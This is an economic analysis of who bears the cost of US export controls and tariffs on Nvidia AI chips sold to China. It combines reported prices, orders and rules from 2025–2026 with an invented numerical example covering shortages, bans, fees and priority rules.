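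How Nvidia and the memory makers divide future gains depends partly on contracts that are not public. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that Nvidia has committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory, including under a deal with SK Hynix. Fixed prices in those contracts would protect Nvidia from further increases, but Kress's warning about next year suggests that many of the contracts don't fix prices.

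TSMC appears to charge less than it could. Its regular price seems well below the market-clearing price, and Nvidia has blamed memory rather than wafers for its falling margin.

TSMC and the memory makers lose little from redirection itself. If Nvidia uses the capacity meant for H200s to make Blackwells or Rubins, the suppliers still sell about as many wafers and as much memory.

### How much reaches cloud customers

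Huang said in August that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia. A 2% cut in Nvidia's prices would therefore lower the cost of building a data centre by about 1.3%, and a 15% increase would raise it by about 10%. The full cost of an hour of computing would change by less, because cloud companies also pay for electricity and staff.

Memory is an even smaller share of the cost. If it makes up half of Nvidia's production costs, it is about an eighth of the price of Nvidia's products and a twelfth of the cost of the data centre. A 10% rise in memory prices, passed on dollar for dollar, would add less than 1% to that last cost. This supports Akimitsu's argument that such inputs barely affect final costs, but the argument is weaker for the increases of 2026. If memory prices doubled, the data centre would cost about 8% more.

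In a shortage, these cost shares are a poor guide to what cloud customers pay. If Nvidia cut its prices by 2% without making more chips, cloud companies would keep the saving rather than lower their rents, because their chips are already fully rented. Extra chips help cloud customers more directly, because cloud companies have to find someone to rent them.

Prices have fallen for people who use AI models rather than rent chips. Cloud companies and AI laboratories usually charge them by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Kress said in November that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, even as rents for every generation of Nvidia's chips rose. Each hour of computing now produces far more tokens, so tokens can get cheaper even when chips cost more to rent.

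## What do the restricted buyers pay?

In the invented example, a ban cost the restricted buyers $200 million if the vendor charged the clearing price and $300 million if it charged less. No company's accounts show the real cost to Chinese firms, but prices, orders and delivery times give some idea of it.

Those losses are the difference between what the chips were worth to the buyers and what they would have paid. A refused firm can reduce its loss by buying weaker chips, buying from an unofficial seller, renting chips abroad, or having its engineers get more out of the hardware it has, though each option has its own cost.

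The main obstacle differs from one product to another.

| Product | Do US rules allow sales to China? | Ordinary price | Price to Chinese buyers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | No | Roughly $570,000–680,000 | Up to $3.4m from unofficial sellers | Washington |
| H200 chip | With a licence | $30,000–34,000 from online sellers in the US | About $27,000 | Beijing |
| RTX Pro 5500 card | Yes | About $11,000 | About $11,000 | The shortage |

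### A card that Nvidia may sell but can't supply

The RTX Pro 5500, the permitted graphics card that Chinese firms have been ordering, is made for professional workstations. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), it has 84 gigabytes of graphics memory and as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, but is weaker than the H200 and B300. Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026) reports that Chinese firms want it mainly for running AI models they have already trained, which takes less computing power than training.

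By October 2026, Chinese firms had ordered more than 6 million of the cards, about half of them for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, citing Bloomberg, put the orders at $70 billion and the price at $11,000 a card, which implies about 6.4 million cards. Nvidia was expected to deliver "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" over the next few months. One percent would be about 64,000 cards, worth $700 million.

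Buyers may eventually receive a larger share of their orders, but still a small one. Kwon reports that Nvidia told some customers to expect 5–10% of what they had ordered, and that it can make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. Even if all of them went to China, more than half of the orders would go unfilled. At 5–10%, the three large firms would receive $1.75–3.5 billion of the $35 billion in cards they ordered. The 1% figure probably reflects the early months, since Nvidia plans to start commercial shipments only in the first quarter of 2027.

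American rules allow Nvidia to fill these orders, but the shortage prevents it. The controls do help to explain why the orders are so large, as Nvidia suggested when it blamed "outdated" curbs for the rush (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). In mid-2025, Chinese firms were reluctant to buy the RTX 6000D, an earlier permitted card with similar performance, because they thought it cost too much for what it could do. Nvidia later discontinued it, and its price in China has reportedly doubled. The firms seem to have changed their minds because they still could not get better chips and computing power became scarcer.

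The controls may also worsen the shortage of this card. Kwon expects Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin. The RTX 5090's processor is nearly as large as the H200's. If the new card's processor is the same size as the RTX 5090's, a wafer of these processors would bring in less than half the revenue of a wafer of H200s. Because the export limits keep the card weak, its price is low, and a vendor short of wafers has little reason to use them for this card. Nvidia could change this by charging more, and the price of the RTX 6000D suggests that Chinese firms would pay.

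The $70 billion is also a poor measure of what Chinese firms would buy. A firm that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. If every firm did so, they would need only 640,000 of the 6.4 million cards ordered, about what Nvidia would deliver at a 10% fill rate. True demand is probably between those two figures.

### How much the controls withhold

A ban can take away only the chips that restricted buyers would otherwise have received. In the invented example, restricted buyers wanted 25,000 chips at the posted price of $25,000, but because of the shortage they got only 20,000 before the ban. The ban took away those 20,000, so counting all unfilled Chinese orders would overstate the effect of the controls.

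An alternative is to estimate what Chinese firms would spend if they could join the queue for Nvidia's chips. If they got the 20–25% of data-centre revenue that China and a few other countries accounted for before October 2023, they would have spent $22–27 billion in the October 2026 quarter. That is roughly $19–25 billion more than actual licensed accelerator sales of $2.4 billion. The estimate is generous because other buyers' demand has grown enormously since 2023, and because it includes chips that Beijing would have kept out.

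Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, and Nvidia's licensed sales up to October were worth about as much as 120,000 chips at $27,000 each.

| H200s ordered by Chinese firms | Approximate number | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Sold under licence by October 2026 | 120,000 | Nothing |
| Not sold, but possibly within the American limit | Up to 880,000 | Mainly Beijing |
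| Beyond the American limit | 1 million | Washington, and possibly the shortage |

The table relies on IFP's estimate that the American rule could have allowed up to a million exports. If Washington might have licensed fewer, more of the middle row would be due to Washington. The shortage explains little of that row, because Nvidia had reportedly made at least that many H200s by early March 2026. To supply the last million, Nvidia would have needed new wafers and memory, which customers elsewhere also wanted.

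### Where Beijing is the cause

*Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached China in the summer, after months of restrictions, in small shipments and on tightly controlled terms. By November, about 600,000 more were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

Rental prices give a rough value for that delay. An H200 rented for about $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025, so a year of continuous use would have cost about $35,000, more than the $27,000 that Chinese firms had agreed to pay to buy the chip. At that rate, 600,000 idle chips represent about $1.75 billion of computing time a month. The true loss is smaller because the rent also covers electricity, buildings and staff, and because the count of 600,000 may be too high. Chinese firms waiting for these chips bear this loss because of their own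 government's decision.

Beijing also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025 to support Chinese suppliers (Stan 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Those centres would have to use Chinese-made accelerators even if Washington dropped all its controls. Private firms such as ByteDance have more freedom, as their orders for the RTX Pro 5500 show.

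### Unofficial prices

Blackwell chips are for sale in China at several times the U.S. price. Downing reported on 9 November that a B300 rack cost $2.8 million on the black market. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by 26 November the price of a B300 server was up to $3.4 million, five to six times the U.S. price, which implies a U.S. price of roughly $570,000–680,000. If the rack and the server are the same kind of machine, the Chinese price rose by about 21% in 17 days, from four to five times the U.S. price. Both figures are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less.

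The buyer of a $3.4 million server pays a premium of about $2.8 million. Nvidia sold the server at the ordinary price, so the premium goes to the resellers who supply the Chinese buyer. Some of it compensates them for the risk of prosecution or of losing the goods, so not all of it is profit. Under the limit on Japanese cars, by contrast, the carmakers collected most of the extra money that American customers paid.

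Nobody knows how many chips are sold this way. Earlier in 2026, prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling around $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. That is about as much as Nvidia earned from licensed accelerators there in the October quarter, although the alleged smuggling may have gone on for much longer.

The unofficial price also overstates what the average refused chip was worth. Suppose 1,000 chips still reach the restricted buyers in the invented example after the ban. They go to the firms that value them most, at $49,000 each, compared with $30,000 before the ban. Multiplying the $19,000 difference by the 20,000 chips these buyers used to purchase gives a loss of $380 million. The true loss from a full ban is $200 million, because most of the firms would never have paid close to $49,000.

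The same is presumably true of the B300. A B300 server normally holds eight chips, and *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports a rental price of $7.19 an hour per chip in late November. At that price, $3.4 million would rent eight B300s continuously for almost seven years. A firm that could rent abroad would have little reason to buy, unless it had to keep its data in China. So the buyers are probably firms with few other options, and the American rule of November 2026, which restricted renting, has probably increased their number.

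### Renting abroad and making do

Until that rule, Chinese firms could legally rent chips that they couldn't buy, and renting was not obviously more expensive for them than for anyone else. In the index that Stan cites, from the start-up Liquid Compute, the B300's rental price rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. For a Chinese firm renting 1,000 of the chips around the clock, the annual bill would have risen from about $40 million to $68 million. Firms in other countries faced the same increase, so the shortage caused it. But the controls pushed some Chinese firms that would have preferred to own chips into renting, which exposed them to such increases.

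A firm that loses its rented chips because of the new rule loses them just as the price is falling for everyone else. ByteDance and Alibaba can probably keep some of their rented capacity, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

Losing access to restricted chips probably hurts Chinese laboratories most when they train new models. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) notes that leading Chinese laboratories still depend heavily on Nvidia's chips for their flagship models, especially for early-stage training, which needs the most computing power. Permitted cards such as the RTX Pro 5500 can help indirectly if a laboratory runs finished models on them and saves its better chips for training.

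Weaker chips also take more engineering work. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and a firm would need 14 RTX Pro 5500s to match that. The 14 cards would cost less, about $154,000 compared with $216,000 for the eight H200s at their reported Chinese price. But their memory is slower, and a model spread over more cards has to pass more data between them, so engineers have to rewrite software to reduce the time the cards spend waiting for each other. Firms don't publish what this work costs them. It is at least partly a one-off expense, since a firm can reuse the software on its next batch of cards, whereas it pays a higher chip price every time it buys.

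### Cloud companies outside China

Some of the cost falls on non-Chinese firms. For example, Nvidia's quota requires its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Five people told the Financial Times that the quota covered only new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff had passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the threshold as a share of revenue and quotes the reaction that it "will definitely hurt business".

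The quota is hardest on cloud companies that built their business around Chinese customers. Suppose a company earns $90 million a year from Chinese firms and $10 million from others, and the quota applied to all of its revenue. Unless it found new customers elsewhere, it could earn at most $9.6 million from Chinese firms, and its total revenue would fall from $100 million to less than $20 million. A company that already earned half of its revenue outside China would lose little. Exempting existing contracts only delays the effect.

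The American rule followed two weeks later and goes further. Cloud companies that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. An executive at one of them told the Financial Times there was "no guidance on execution", according to TechSpot. Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule.

Dell and Supermicro then told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their server orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). TechSpot's sources said this would depend on how long Nvidia and its partners took to work out how to comply.

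Each buyer's cost depends on what it had already paid for. A company can cancel a server order or resell a server fairly easily, but it can't move a building or a power connection. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. Some of its bankers have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance may drop the deal. In that case, Aolani, its lenders and ByteDance would share the cost.

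Cloud companies in the Asia-Pacific region that had been selling to Chinese firms now have excess capacity and are trying to rent it out in the United States and Western Europe, according to Ronit Jain, the head of Liquid Compute. The B300's rental price fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Redirected capacity should lower rents, though some of that fall may have come before the American rule. For a company with 1,000 B300s rented around the clock, the lower price means about $4.6 million less revenue a year. A month without customers would cost it about $5.2 million, so the time it takes to find new customers matters more than the price they pay.

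Others are selling the chips. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the rule took effect, and that two people told CNBC the chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. The sellers should find buyers, because a new order for B300s takes 26–40 weeks to arrive. A buyer who needs chips quickly might even pay more than the seller did.

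The local cloud companies' customers in the four countries also lose, including those with no connection to China. A Thai bank that planned to rent from a new data centre in Bangkok will have to wait or find another provider. The rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so American cloud companies are well placed to win that business. They still need a licence for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

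Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before, but this includes some revenue from Taiwan and China, so it is a poor guide to how many servers the halt affects. On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, Kress said that Nvidia expected its results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. If she is right, Nvidia can sell the servers to customers elsewhere, and the Southeast Asian buyers will bear most of the cost of the halt.

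## Who pays when the control is a fee or a priority rule?

Governments can restrict a sale without banning it. Since August 2025 the United States has also tried charging for permission to sell to China and giving American customers priority. Both spread the cost differently from a ban.

### The 15% share and the 25% charge

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, which for Nvidia meant the H20. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it, as Gordon reported. Nvidia warned in a filing that any such request could lead to litigation.

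Nvidia probably never paid the 15% fee on its H20 sales. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, gave two House committees an interview under oath on 2 December 2026, according to *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He said he had told the administration that the company would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (News Made Clear, 2026) notes that this doesn't establish whether Nvidia paid anything. The fee on Nvidia's $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 would have been only $7.5 million. AMD would have owed about $59 million on the MI308s it sold in China in the last quarter of 2025, but Teter's testimony doesn't cover AMD.

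The charge on the H200 has a firmer legal basis. Trump presented it in December 2025 as a 25% fee for allowing the sales, according to JD Supra, but it took effect in January 2026 as an import duty. His proclamation in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for other countries. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a duty on imports not intended for use in the United States.

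The United States can charge an import duty on chips going from Taiwan to China only because of the export rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued at the same time. The bureau offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, after an American laboratory has tested a sample there, and still refuses shipments from abroad by default. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where the importer owes the duty. American customs law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that leave the country again, but the proclamation rules out refunds. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

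The total collected doesn't seem to be public, but Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of it. Its licensed sales came to at most about $3.3 billion over the two quarters to October, and 25% of that is about $0.8 billion. In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

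The true figure could be much lower, because the duty depends on the chip's value at import. If customs officers used what Nvidia pays its manufacturers, perhaps $6,750 for a $27,000 chip at its usual margin, the duty would be only about $1,700. It could also be higher, because the duty is due when a chip arrives, before any customer has paid. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong all took this route, the duty at full value would be about $4 billion, whether or not Beijing let them in.

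### Who bears a 25% charge?

If the charge applies to the full price of a $27,000 H200, the government takes $6,750 and the vendor keeps $20,250. The vendor then receives $3,375 for each of the chip's six memory stacks, compared with $4,500 without the charge. A vendor short of memory would therefore get more revenue per stack from a B200, which uses eight stacks, if it sold for more than $27,000. Without the charge, the B200 would have to sell for more than $36,000.

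Suppose open buyers do pay $36,000 for a B200. An H200 uses three-quarters as much memory, so the vendor needs to keep $27,000 from each one. Because the charge leaves the vendor with three-quarters of the price, the Chinese buyer has to pay $36,000 as well. Chinese firms would be paying as much for an H200 as other firms pay for a chip with 2.3 times the processing power, and the charge would work like a ban for those that refused.

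In the invented example, the vendor keeps three-quarters of what a restricted buyer pays, so it sells to that buyer only if this share is at least what an open buyer would pay. If the vendor charges market-clearing prices, restricted buyers pay about $38,800 per chip, of which the government takes $9,700, and they buy about 11,200 chips instead of 20,000. Open buyers take the rest, and their price falls from $30,000 to about $29,100. If the vendor instead posts a price of $25,000 and has a queue, it has to charge restricted buyers $33,300 to net the same amount per chip, and they buy about 16,700 chips.

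| Compared with no control | Ban, clearing price | 25% charge, clearing price | 25% charge, $25,000 posted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | −$200m | −$88m | 0 |
| Open buyers | +$180m | +$74m | +$16m |
| Restricted buyers | −$200m | −$138m | −$161m |
| Government | 0 | +$108m | +$139m |
| Net (rounded) | −$220m | −$43m | −$6m |

Restricted buyers bear about 91% of the charge when chips sell at the clearing price, and all of it when there is a queue. The vendor can sell to somebody else, as it can under a ban, so it does not bear the whole charge as the landlords did in the tax on flats.

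If the vendor, the open buyers and the government are all American, Americans gain about $95 million from the charge and lose $20 million from a ban. These figures leave out the security harm from the 11,200 chips that the restricted buyers still receive, which the control is meant to prevent.

Nvidia says it can't pass the tariff on to its Chinese customers. Kress's remark that the H200 sales had below-average margins fits this. If an H200 costs a quarter of its $27,000 price to make, a 25% tariff on the full price would cut Nvidia's gross margin on it from 75% to 50%. Nvidia probably couldn't pass the tariff on because many of these H200s were already in a warehouse. Some customers could reportedly get the same chip for $17,000–19,000, so the next available buyer was offering less than the $20,250 Nvidia kept from a Chinese sale. If Nvidia could get $18,000 elsewhere, it would gain from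 selling to China at any price above $24,000. In effect, Nvidia had H200s to spare even though its factories were at full capacity. Still, nobody outside Nvidia knows what Chinese firms would have paid without the tariff.

The vendor would also have borne most of the same charge on the H20. Few buyers outside China wanted that chip, so 85% of the Chinese price was far more than the vendor could have got for it elsewhere.

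When the vendor has spare capacity, its alternative to a sale is an idle production line, so it will accept much less per chip. In the invented example, suppose such a vendor has production costs of $7,500 a chip and can set a separate price for restricted buyers. Its most profitable price for them is $28,750 without the charge and $30,000 with it, so the buyers pay $1,250 of the $7,500 charge and the vendor absorbs the other $6,250. The split depends on how buyers react to a higher price. If they would switch to a Chinese chip as soon as the price rose, the vendor would have to bear the whole charge.

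### The January 2026 rule

The January rule covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, as long as they were already on sale in the United States. The exporter also has to show that its customer will keep military users and other barred parties from using the chips remotely. Three further conditions protect American supply:

- *The cap.* The total processing power of a product that the exporter sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped of the same product to American customers for use in the United States since launch.
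- *No delay.* The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times".
- *No diversion.* The exporter certifies that the sale will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

Applications without the certificates go back to the presumption of denial.

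The two certificates restrict the vendor most in a shortage, when a refusal costs it least. If TSMC and the memory makers are full, a new H200 for China almost certainly displaces something, as IFP concluded. Read literally, the rule would then stop Nvidia from making new H200s for China, though it could still export finished ones that no American buyer wanted. Once factories have room, a new H200 displaces nothing and the vendor can truthfully sign both certificates.

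The match isn't perfect. The delay certificate covers the exporter's own orders, but the diversion certificate covers chips from any designer. If an H200 would take capacity from Google's TPUs, for example, Nvidia has to give up the sale and Google gets the wafers. Both certificates also protect only chips for use in the United States. If an H200 for China delayed a Blackwell for a Japanese cloud company, Nvidia could sign truthfully and the Japanese company would have to wait.

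"Normal lead times" is also ambiguous. New orders for B300s were taking 26–40 weeks in November 2026. If that counts as normal, an export could lengthen the queue by a few weeks without causing a "delay" under the rule. The rule includes no method for deciding what is normal. IFP suggests that the bureau ask applicants for private information about orders, prices and delivery times. It also argues that finished H200s fail the test if even one American customer would buy them at the price offered to China.

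The bureau doesn't seem to have applied the conditions very strictly. Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Ten allowances would total one million chips, which is the top of IFP's estimate of what the cap permits (787,000 to one million) and close to the 950,000 H200s that IFP thought Nvidia had in stock in March. The bureau may therefore have treated most of these sales as coming from stock, although Nvidia had made about 250,000 of the chips in stock earlier that year, during the shortage.

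The cap depends on past American sales, so spare supply doesn't raise it. For an ageing chip, the cap hardly grows. Even if all 23,000 H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter of 2025 had been H200s for American users, they would have added only 11,500 chips to the cap.

A binding cap also changes who pays the 25% charge. In the invented example, a cap of 10,000 chips let the vendor sell to restricted buyers at $40,000 each and earn slightly more than with no control. If the government then takes 25%, the price stays at $40,000, because that is the price at which restricted buyers want exactly 10,000 chips. The vendor keeps $30,000 per chip, still a little more than the $29,000 that open buyers pay, so it keeps selling to restricted buyers. The government collects $100 million, all of it from the scarcity premium that the cap gave the vendor, which ends up $90 million worse off than with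 no control.

### Bills to put American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give American customers first refusal on advanced chips before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would let Congress review and block chip exports to such countries, much as it can with arms sales. Mast's committee approved it in January 2026, and IFP still described it as proposed legislation in late March. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

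A right of first refusal matters only if American buyers want more chips at the price the Chinese buyer is offering. When the vendor in the invented example charges the clearing price of $30,000, open buyers already have all the chips they want at that price, so nobody uses the right and the restricted buyers keep their 20,000 chips. When the vendor charges $25,000, open buyers are short of chips and take all 20,000, so the result is the same as under a ban.

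Congressional review could cost the vendor more. If Congress blocked a sale after the vendor had made the chips, the vendor would be left with stock that might have no other buyer, as happened with the H20. To avoid this, the vendor might wait for approval before starting production, which would delay the restricted buyers' chips.

Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, arguing that the company never deprives American customers in order to serve others, so the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. It said much the same about its licensed H200 sales. IFP replied that new H200s share scarce inputs with newer chips. That makes Nvidia's argument weak for H200s made in 2026, though it is strong for those already made and unsold.

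If Nvidia were right about all of them, giving American buyers first refusal would cost it little, because none would ever use the right. Nvidia would still face a delay while it offered each batch to American customers, and the risk that Chinese firms would turn to Huawei rather than accept second place in the queue. A sold-out vendor can bear both more easily than one looking for customers.

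## How does the answer change once supply catches up with demand?

So far, the vendor in the invented example has had too few chips to meet demand. Suppose it can now make 200,000 chips a year instead of 100,000. It still charges $25,000 per chip, and at that price open buyers still want 130,000 chips and restricted buyers 25,000. Each chip costs $8,000 to make, a little more than before because memory costs more.

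The vendor sells 155,000 chips without a ban and 130,000 with one, and has spare capacity either way. Open buyers already have every chip they want at $25,000, so they don't buy the 25,000 chips that restricted buyers would have bought. The vendor loses $625 million in revenue but saves $200 million by not making those chips, so its gross profit falls by $425 million. Restricted buyers lose about $310 million, and open buyers gain nothing.

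Once supply catches up with demand, the ban causes a net loss of about $740 million, compared with $220 million in the shortage. In the shortage, the ban moves chips to buyers who value them somewhat less. After supply catches up, it stops the vendor from making chips that would have cost $8,000 each and been worth $37,500 on average to the restricted buyers.

### When the vendor starts to lose

A formula gives the number of sales that a ban costs a vendor with a posted price:

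lost sales = max(0, min(capacity, total demand) − open demand)

Without a ban, the vendor sells as many chips as it can make or as many as buyers want, whichever is smaller. That number minus the demand from unrestricted buyers is the number of chips that only restricted buyers would take. If the result is zero or negative, the vendor loses no sales to the ban.

| Capacity | Sales without a ban | Sales with a ban | Lost sales | Lost gross profit |
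|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 140,000 | 140,000 | 130,000 | 10,000 | $170m |
| 200,000 | 155,000 | 130,000 | 25,000 | $425m |

Lost sales start once capacity reaches 130,000 chips, enough to supply every open buyer. Each further chip of capacity adds one lost sale until capacity reaches 155,000. After that, lost sales stay at 25,000.

Between those two points, there would be a shortage without a ban, but the vendor would still lose sales under one. At a capacity of 140,000, for example, buyers would want 15,000 more chips than the vendor could make. If the vendor had been sharing out its chips in proportion to demand, restricted buyers would have received about 22,600. After a ban, open buyers would take about 12,600 of those, and the vendor would have no customer for the other 10,000.

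To show that the controls cost the vendor nothing, there must therefore be a queue of buyers it is still allowed to sell to, waiting for something it can make with the same capacity. A long list of unfilled Chinese orders isn't enough. Nvidia had no such queue for its finished H200s in 2025, when it had hundreds of thousands in stock and other customers had moved on to Blackwells.

### Cutting the price

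A vendor with idle capacity can try to win back sales by charging less. In the invented example, with a capacity of 200,000 chips and a ban in place, the most profitable price is $23,000, at which open buyers take 150,000 chips. The extra 20,000 chips earn the vendor $300 million, but it loses $260 million by charging $2,000 less for each of the 130,000 it was already selling, so it gains only $40 million. To use all its capacity, it would have to charge $18,000, and it would earn less than if it had kept its price at $25,000.

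The $40 million still overstates the effect of the price cut, because a vendor with this much slack would also want to lower its price without a ban. Without a ban, its best single price for both groups is about $23,500. If it charges its best price both with and without the ban, the ban costs it $408 million and saves open buyers about $80 million.

A price cut helps more soon after supply catches up with demand. At a capacity of 140,000, the vendor can cut its price to $24,000 and sell every chip, which reduces its loss from $170 million to $140 million. Rival vendors with idle capacity would increase the loss, since each vendor would have to match the others' cuts on all its sales.

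### Suppliers and promised purchases

Firms further up the supply chain also start to lose revenue once supply catches up with demand. Of the $625 million that restricted buyers would have paid, $200 million would have covered production, and most of that would have gone to the firms that make the processors and memory. In a shortage, those firms would have sold the vendor nearly as much for use in other chips.

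The vendor's purchase commitments determine how it and its suppliers share the loss. If it has none, it orders fewer parts and the suppliers lose the $200 million. If it has to pay for the parts anyway, it saves nothing by making fewer chips and can lose the full $625 million.

According to Boardroom Alpha, Nvidia's supply-related commitments grew from $50.3 billion in late October 2025 to $390 billion a year later. Nvidia's quarterly cost of sales rose from about $15 billion to $29 billion over the same period, so the commitments went from covering about ten months of production costs to more than three years. At the revenue Nvidia expects next year, they would cover about two years. In a glut, these agreements would make a ban more expensive for Nvidia. How much more would depend on whether Nvidia can delay or cancel some of the purchases, and the contracts are private.

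### Evidence from firms without a queue

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American suppliers when the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The study uses the Commerce Department's lists of restricted foreign organisations, chiefly the Entity List. American firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on that list and usually don't get one. The researchers matched the listed Chinese firms to a database of business relationships to find out who had been supplying them.

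They then compared each affected supplier with similar-sized American firms in the same industry that exported to China, but not to the listed firms. The comparison ran from three years before the restriction to three years after. For share prices, they looked at 250 events affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, relative to what the market would predict | −2.5% within 20 days |
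| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The fall in share prices reduced the market value of the average affected supplier by $857 million, and of all affected suppliers combined by $130 billion. These figures are roughly the future profits investors thought the firms had lost, so they aren't comparable with one year's revenue.

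Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that suppliers replaced their lost customers. Over the next three years, the suppliers had about as many American customers as before, and the share of customers from Europe or from Asian allies did not rise significantly. They also dropped unlisted Chinese customers at a rate 50–75% higher than comparable firms did and took on far fewer new ones, so a control can reduce a vendor's sales by more than the sales it prohibits. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared those customers would resell the goods to listed firms or face restrictions next.

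The size of the fall in revenue fits a market where supply has caught up with demand. On average, about 9% of an affected supplier's customers were Chinese, and its revenue fell by nearly the same percentage. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some customers buy far more than others. But a supplier with other buyers waiting should have lost much less, because it could have sold the goods to them instead.

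The study doesn't measure spare capacity, so it can't show that slack caused the losses. Many of the suppliers probably made specialised products, which can be hard to sell elsewhere even when factories are full, as Nvidia found with the H20. The researchers also left 17 cases out of the revenue and profit results, which may raise those estimates slightly. In these cases, the first restriction on a customer was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

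The lists also differ from the chip rules because they name particular customers. Still, the study is probably a better guide than Nvidia's accounts from 2023 to 2026 to what controls cost a vendor in ordinary times.

The first chip controls, in autumn 2022, came when Nvidia had chips to spare. Demand for gaming cards had collapsed, and Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to October was about half that of a year earlier. It also took a $702 million inventory charge that quarter, which it blamed largely on weaker demand from Chinese data centres. Nvidia quickly brought out the less powerful A800 for China. In 2026, it expected to fill only a small share of Chinese orders for the RTX Pro 5500, which the rules allow it to sell. A vendor with spare supply has a much stronger reason to design a product it may still sell to restricted buyers.

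The October 2022 rules also covered chipmaking equipment, including equipment made by two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Applied Materials, which still had more orders than it could fill, warned that the rules would cut its sales that quarter by $250–550 million. Its sales came to $6.75 billion, slightly above the midpoint of the forecast it had made before the rules. Lam expected the rules to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2–2.5 billion. Its revenue fell by much more, about a quarter, because memory makers around the world had cut their spending, and Lam had few other customers to turn to. Both companies also sold a lot of older equipment to China, which the rules allowed, so neither case shows the effect of the controls alone.

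### How close is slack?

In August 2026, Nvidia's Kress said she expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the financial year ending in January 2028 (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026)). On 1 December, after Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive, she repeated the forecast of 75% revenue growth for that year and said demand still exceeded supply despite the new export controls (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026)). If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, 75% growth would take its annual revenue from about $424 billion to about $741 billion.

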